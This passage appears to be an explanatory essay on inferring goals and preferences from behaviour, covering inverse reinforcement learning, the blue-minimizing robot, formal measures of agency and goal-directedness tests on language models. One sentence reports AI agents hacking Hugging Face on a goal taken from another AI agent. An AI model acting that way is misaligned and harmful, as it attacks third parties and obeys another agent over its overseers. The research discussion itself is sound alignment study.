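No explanation, including the correct one, can therefore be much simpler than those three. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction and leaves the behavior unchanged. An AI that relied on simplicity would so have little reason to conclude that someone wants to live rather than that they want to die and are very bad at achieving it.

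The result holds only for reasonable programming languages, since someone could design a language that gives any chosen explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the correct explanation of a human is considerably more complex than the three in the table, but they don't prove it. In the 2018 conference version of the paper, they argue that a correct explanation would need a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include many such quantities. This is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't pick out the correct explanation even if all of them are equally simple.

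Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't eliminate the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex eliminates all three explanations, but an observer could then use the indifferent planner for some situations and the made-up reward for the rest, dividing the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires.

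### What an added assumption can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. Observation alone can't supply them. Economists who infer preferences from purchases, for example, assume that the buyer chose rationally. People must make such assumptions in everyday life too, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. They likely assume that other people work roughly as they do, which an AI can't assume as easily.

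Another kind of evidence is how the agent computes its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the cards favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If someone could read Alice's algorithm and found that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above one half, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

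An observer can infer preferences from an algorithm only if they know what its parts represent, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled. The blue-minimizing robot is an easier case because Alexander published its program. The program never uses a reward, so the explanation that the system is indifferent, which would be absurd for Alice, seems right for the robot.

### Learning from imperfect people

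Research since then has made the necessary assumptions more explicit, but it still depends on them. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work and a parallel literature in economics. They conclude that nobody can uniquely recover rewards and beliefs from behavior without strong prior assumptions, and they find relatively little work on agents whose rationality is limited. The methods predict well when the assumptions are approximately right, as they probably are for drivers, most of whom want to reach their destination. Google Maps researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

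Even if an agent is perfectly rational, its behavior doesn't fully determine its preferences. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the behavior of an agent that is optimal in the standard model determines its reward only up to "shaping" terms, however much data there is. A shaping term adds Φ(s) to the reward in the current state s and subtracts β times the expected Φ of the next state, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and β is the discount applied to the future. Each step adds back what the previous step subtracted, so over an endless run the total changes only by Φ of the starting state. No action can affect that amount, so the agent behaves the same under either reward.

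Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong reward if the agent doesn't choose in the way the method assumes, and the error may not show in the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard model can find a reward that explains any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the method will return a well-defined reward even if it isn't the agent's own.

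In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) appear at first to escape the problem, because they recover good rewards from demonstrators who all perform badly. In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, with zero as the ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

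But Kim and colleagues have to declare in advance how far from optimal each demonstrator might be. A tight limit excludes the perverse explanation, under which the demonstrators would be doing terribly. It doesn't exclude a reward that is the same for everything, which is similar to the indifferent explanation. To avoid choosing such a reward, they assume that some baseline policy is substantially worse than the demonstrators, and pick the reward that makes the gap between them largest. These assumptions are sensible for people crossing a grid. If nobody knows the right limit, they suggest adjusting it while monitoring how well the system performs, which requires some other way to recognize good performance.

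Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary how rational they assume people are from one choice to the next. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually assume that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and β measures the person's rationality. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person almost always chooses the better response. Developers normally use the same β for everyone. Horter and colleagues had a language model judge whether each choice looked biased, and lowered β for the ones that did. The trained models then favored unbiased answers more often, even when biased choices outnumbered correct ones by three to one in the training data.

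Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences which bias obscures. The assumption is easiest to accept for their test questions, which come from datasets designed to expose known errors, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. There are no correct answers to check Bob's jail sentences against, so a judge that marked one of them as biased would be deciding what Bob ought to think about theft.

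Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain the driving only by adding a reward for visiting ice, and it imitated the driver badly. Its driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided an ice patch that the original often crossed. Banerjee and colleagues instead estimated what simulated drivers were overlooking, which took about 12 minutes of driving in a realistic simulator. However, they gave their method the drivers' reward, and left inferring the reward and the bias together to future work. Behavior alone may not distinguish drivers who overlook ice from drivers who enjoy it, which is the kind of ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann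 warned about.

### A robot that wants something about a world that doesn't exist

Behavior also leaves open what an agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity about an agent's model of the world, which matters for predicting what the agent will do after its surroundings change. In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai had raised a more awkward version of the problem by asking what the grid-world robot wants, given that it plans over a flat grid of colored cells and the world contains no such grid.

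Reading the source code won't reveal what the robot prefers, because its utility function and planner are already known, and the utility function is about cells that don't exist. A miner who wants to placate the kobolds likewise has a preference about something that doesn't exist. An engineer trying to help the robot could destroy objects that reflect blue light, or change the camera so that the grid contains less blue, and nothing in the robot favors either way of translating its goal into the real world. One commenter suggested that the robot wants whichever action leads to the fewest blue cells in its current model. This describes the robot accurately, but, as the commenter admitted, the rule probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world.

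The LessWrong user steven0461 argued that the robot doesn't care what it wants, but humans do care what they want because they have structure that the robot lacks. An observer can consult that structure instead of only watching what people do on autopilot. If his own concepts turned out not to fit the world, steven0461 would say that he had some guesses and would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He also saw nothing irrational in wanting something other than what his behavior suggested. On this view, extrapolating a person's preferences means asking whatever system the person would like to have answer the question, which resembles Alexander's appeal to reflective equilibrium.

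Someone replied that this would make values very diverse, because philosophical intuitions vary much more between people than primitive desires do. Another commenter objected that a robot could give the same answers. If asked who should decide what it wants, this robot would describe a wiser, kinder and better-informed version of itself, admit that the description was probably inadequate, and invite the questioner to examine its source code, but it would then go back to shooting at blue objects.

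The objection shows that answers alone aren't enough. An answer is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it, and an observer still has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about themselves. But steven0461 was relying on the structure behind the answers, which the imitation robot mostly lacks. Its speech about wisdom doesn't affect its laser, whereas the people in de Wit's experiments changed what they did when someone told them that a wrist was safe. A better imitation would need reflection that could redirect the laser, and then it would be much less obvious that the robot's answers were a sham.

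### A robot that asks what it is for

In 2021 Armstrong returned to the blue-minimizing robot and imagined a surgical version trained with a reward each time it destroyed something blue. The robot starts out shooting blue things, then notices that many of them share other features that distinguish cancer cells. The match is imperfect, since some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells aren't, and some dye floats freely in the body. The robot also receives less reward when it fires too hard. It infers from all this that its reward is probably a rough approximation to something else, perhaps destroying cancer.

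At this point the robot becomes cautious. It restricts itself to actions that make sense under several possible goals, and asks its programmers which goal they meant. As it grows more capable it repeats the process, and eventually detects systematic biases in their answers. It then considers what idealized, less biased versions of the programmers would say, along with facts about its origin, such as its design by a surgical team. Once it can predict and manipulate people so well that it learns nothing new from their answers, it stays cautious permanently. Armstrong stressed that a trained robot would not do this naturally, and that designers would have to build it in.

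Armstrong wants the robot to try to work out the goal that, in Alexander's version, only its designers had. To do this, the robot must assume that the reward is a flawed attempt to express what the designers wanted, which is the kind of normative assumption his theorem requires. Without that assumption, the robot could notice every mismatch between blue and cancer and still keep shooting blue, because shooting blue earned the reward.

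Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs for advanced AI, considered which of the steps anyone could build. He expected the early ones to happen to some extent by default, because a learning system that models the world well will learn that blue and cancer are related but different. Making the robot conservative also seemed possible to him, but getting it to ask its programmers seemed very hard. The robot's concepts would be layers of statistical patterns in its sensory input and motor output, with no straightforward way to show them to a person. The robot would also need a rule for when to ask, since asking too often would make it much less useful, and Byrnes saw no principled way to choose one.

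Byrnes did not know how anyone would implement the later steps of Armstrong's procedure, in which the robot keeps revising its goal and discounts its programmers' biases. He had pictured something simpler, in which the robot offers a menu of possible goals and treats the programmers' selection as the truth, but such a robot could not decide that the programmers were mistaken. The obvious alternative is to make the robot want to extrapolate its concepts well, in the same way that it wants anything else. Byrnes thought this very risky. He added that Armstrong's procedure would contribute nothing to this plan, because the designers would just be building a robot that wants to be helpful and hoping that it worked out the rest.

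## When a system can be said to have goals

Alexander could predict the computer player in the strategy game Civilization IV fairly well by assuming that it wanted to win. He had not read its code, which he guessed ran to thousands or millions of lines, and he doubted that he could work out its next move by hand even if he understood all of them. But if he left a city undefended on the border, he expected an attack, and if he built too many mounted units, he expected pikemen. He predicted people in the same way. Nobody can trace Barack Obama's neurons, but in 2011 anyone could say that Obama would not bomb Toronto the next day, because it would serve none of his aims.

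Alexander thought this was why observers called the robot a blue-minimizer. People who can't follow a mechanism assume it has a purpose, and that usually lets them predict what it will do next. A doctor who forgets the reflexes that control the heart will rarely be far wrong in assuming that it does whatever pumps blood well. The assumption fails when the mechanism doesn't serve the supposed purpose. If someone changed the rules of Civilization IV so that the player with the fewest cities won, but left the computer player's code alone, the computer player would presumably keep capturing cities and lose.

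One of Alexander's readers noticed the resemblance to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For some things, predicting from physical makeup works better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that someone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly.

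Another reader objected that if goals are only a convenient fiction, beliefs must be one too, since anyone who takes the stance assigns both together. The reader preferred to reject any definition of goals that humans failed to meet. This is a good objection to calling goals fictions, but a description can be useful without being a fiction. If assuming a goal predicts a system's behavior well under many different conditions, there must be a reason, which may lie in the system or in whoever built it.

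In the robot's case, the goal belonged to its builders. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals apart from their operators', but thinks AI agents are different. In July 2026, hundreds of them began hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and they got the goal from another AI agent rather than a person.

### Agents and devices

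Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A "device" description says directly which output follows which input, while an "agent" description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. Let M(agent) be the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behavior, and let M(device) be the same for the device descriptions. If the two kinds start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

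P(agent | behavior) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the device description, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. In the agent description, it headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The device description was more probable when the triangle ran in circles and when it turned at every wall, although an observer might say in the second case that it wanted to avoid walls.

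In ordinary surroundings, the blue-minimizing robot would probably score near one half, because "fire when the blue value passes the threshold" and "get rid of blue things" are similarly short and predict the same shots. In the hologram room, the predictions differ. Suppose an agent that understood the projector would still fire at the hologram half the time, whereas the device always fires. If the robot fires on all ten of its visits, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in favor of the device. An observer could save the agent description by adding an exception for holograms to the goal, but a version of the method that gives longer goals a lower starting probability would penalize each exception, which quantifies Alexander's complaint about overfitting.

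However, classifying systems by this calculation gives different results from Alexander's distinction. The Go program AlphaGo contained a network that could play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing its goal as winning at Go takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues therefore treat it as a strong candidate for the intentional stance, even though it may be a behavior-executor in Alexander's sense. Their formula shows which description serves an observer better, given the observer's starting assumptions, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

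### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues argue that Orseau's method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method uses only what a system actually does.

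Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips on ice and goes the other way. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can then make three changes, each time giving the mouse enough trials to learn about them:

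1. Make the mouse slip three times out of four. Choosing left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so a mouse that is after cheese should switch.
2. Make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and vary the ice again. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and vary the location of the cheese. If the mouse stops responding, its earlier changes were for the sake of their results.

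Kenton and colleagues prove that a general version of this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals if agents respond optimally and the experimenter can make them aware of every change. The second condition is hard to meet with animals and machines, but with people the experimenter can usually just tell them what has changed. The devaluation experiments on rats and students used much the same logic, except that they changed the value of the outcome.

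Suppose someone replaces the robot's laser with one that paints things blue. The robot keeps firing and fills the room with blue, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the new laser, they would have written a different program. The robot *together with its design process* therefore counts as an agent, and Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat. This supports Alexander's claim that the goal belonged to the designers and gives a way to check it.

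They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer adapts, so they consider the training process to be the agent. This is less convincing for a language model. Its weights also stay fixed after training, but it can change its behavior when told that the rules have changed.

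Yudkowsky's comment on the robot treated adapting to changes and having a model of the world together, and the two are also connected mathematically. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt using an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which one works, and an experimenter makes the factor present with probability α. Suppose treatment A works only when the factor is present and treatment B only when it is absent. An agent that switches between them at α = 0.6 must be treating B as 1.5 times as effective as A, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. By repeating this procedure, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the agent's goal.

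A system that adapts well to enough changes therefore behaves as if it had an accurate model. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the goal, and it doesn't establish whether or how the system represents the model internally. Having a model also doesn't guarantee that a system will adapt. Wei Dai's grid-world robot plans with a model but never adapts to the hologram.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

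MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They predict the probability of action d in situation s as

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where U is the proposed utility, E[U | d, s] is its expected value after the action, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. As before, β measures rationality. If there are n actions, the score for a single decision is the average of

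log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)

over what the system actually does, using whichever β predicts best. For longer tasks they use a version of the formula that looks ahead.

Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, in which systems that do worse than chance get negative scores.

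The lens shows why the sign matters for the robot. Suppose half the scenes contain one blue object, the robot can shoot or move on, and U is −1 for each blue object left standing. Scenes without blue add nothing to the score, because neither action affects U in them.

| Lens | What happens to blue objects | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | The robot destroys all of them | 0.35 | 0.35 |
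| Always on | The robot spares all of them | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| On in half the scenes, at random | The robot destroys half of them | 0 | 0 |

An observer who tested the robot only without the lens would give it the highest goal-directedness score the formula allows in this setting. Testing it both with and without the lens would reduce the score to zero. The formula therefore accounts for Alexander's change of context only if the observer includes the changed situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that predict behavior well only in familiar conditions.

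The observer also has to choose what U can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. They also advise reading a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, since a system may be pursuing something that nobody measured.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

All three proposals leave choices to the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no proposal could avoid this. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to that goal, and they argue that each condition depends on a prior choice:

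- **The boundary.** An observer can treat a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **The source of action.** This depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had said of their own method.
- **The goal.** Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, so the observer needs some principle for ruling out empty goals.
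- **Adaptation.** The robot does different things when it sees blue and when it doesn't, which looks adaptive, but it always follows the same rule, which looks fixed.

The argument shows that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question, because Kenton's procedure finds an agent only if the model of the robot includes its designers. Alexander and Kennaway disagreed about whether the robot had a goal, but both expected it to keep shooting the hologram, so the argument doesn't show that the robot's behavior depends on anyone's frame. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames give much better predictions than others. They suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose, and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

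Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples give little support to this conclusion. In one, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it moves, so random movement is as good as any other. MacDermott's formula gives zero if every move has the same outcome, which is reasonable because the mouse's behavior then offers no evidence about what it wants.

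Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for something else, much as the lens separates "destroy blue objects" from "fire at whatever the camera registers as blue". But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. A measurement can therefore favor one goal on a list over the others, but it can't show that the list is complete. Rajcic and Søgaard add a practical difficulty. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

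Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system, because two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a mouse may reliably find cheese while tracking only something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and researchers who look inside models usually study a network's activity while it works rather than its raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept measurement as a practical tool if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations.

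### Experiments on language models

When a language model does a task badly, it may lack the ability or it may fail to use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Models could measure as often as they liked, and averaging four measurements would halve the error. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimeters and the tallest pair averages 17. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 but reaches only 16.2, it gains 1.2 centimeters over a random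 pair out of a possible 1.8, so it scores about 0.67. To estimate what each model could do, the researchers gave it only the measuring task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all well behind today's best, were tested in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

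Some of the tasks tested persistence. In one, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In another, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. These setbacks don't call for a new method. The blue-minimizing robot would do very well at rebuilding, since it never stops shooting the hologram. Everitt and colleagues noticed a similar problem with counting repeated measurements, because a language model can get stuck in a loop that looks like determination.

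The formula also depends on what counts as an ability. The robot's turret could presumably point at the gray projector, but its program never makes it do so. The robot is failing to use an ability if its abilities include everything the turret can physically do, but it is doing its best if they include only what the program can make it do.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to Alexander's test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated the grids or swapped the start and the goal, so the model had not merely learned to favor one direction.

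They then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A pure behavior-executor with a rule for fetching keys would have fetched it every time. GPT-OSS-20B mostly adjusted to the missing door but kept a trace of something like Alexander's cookie urge. No run changed what an action did, for instance by making "left" move right, which is the test Kenton and colleagues propose.

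Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the cells correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. Even so, many of the errors look like sensible steps based on an inaccurate map, rather as Wei Dai imagined.

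This is more than Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment would lead one to expect from looking inside a model. But Arghal and colleagues mostly decoded the location of the goal square, and a system can represent a location without trying to get there. To show that the model used this information, they would have to change it and see the model change course. Changing the activity in one layer at a time, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they changed all the layers at once, and then only at the positions that held the grid or came just before the answer.
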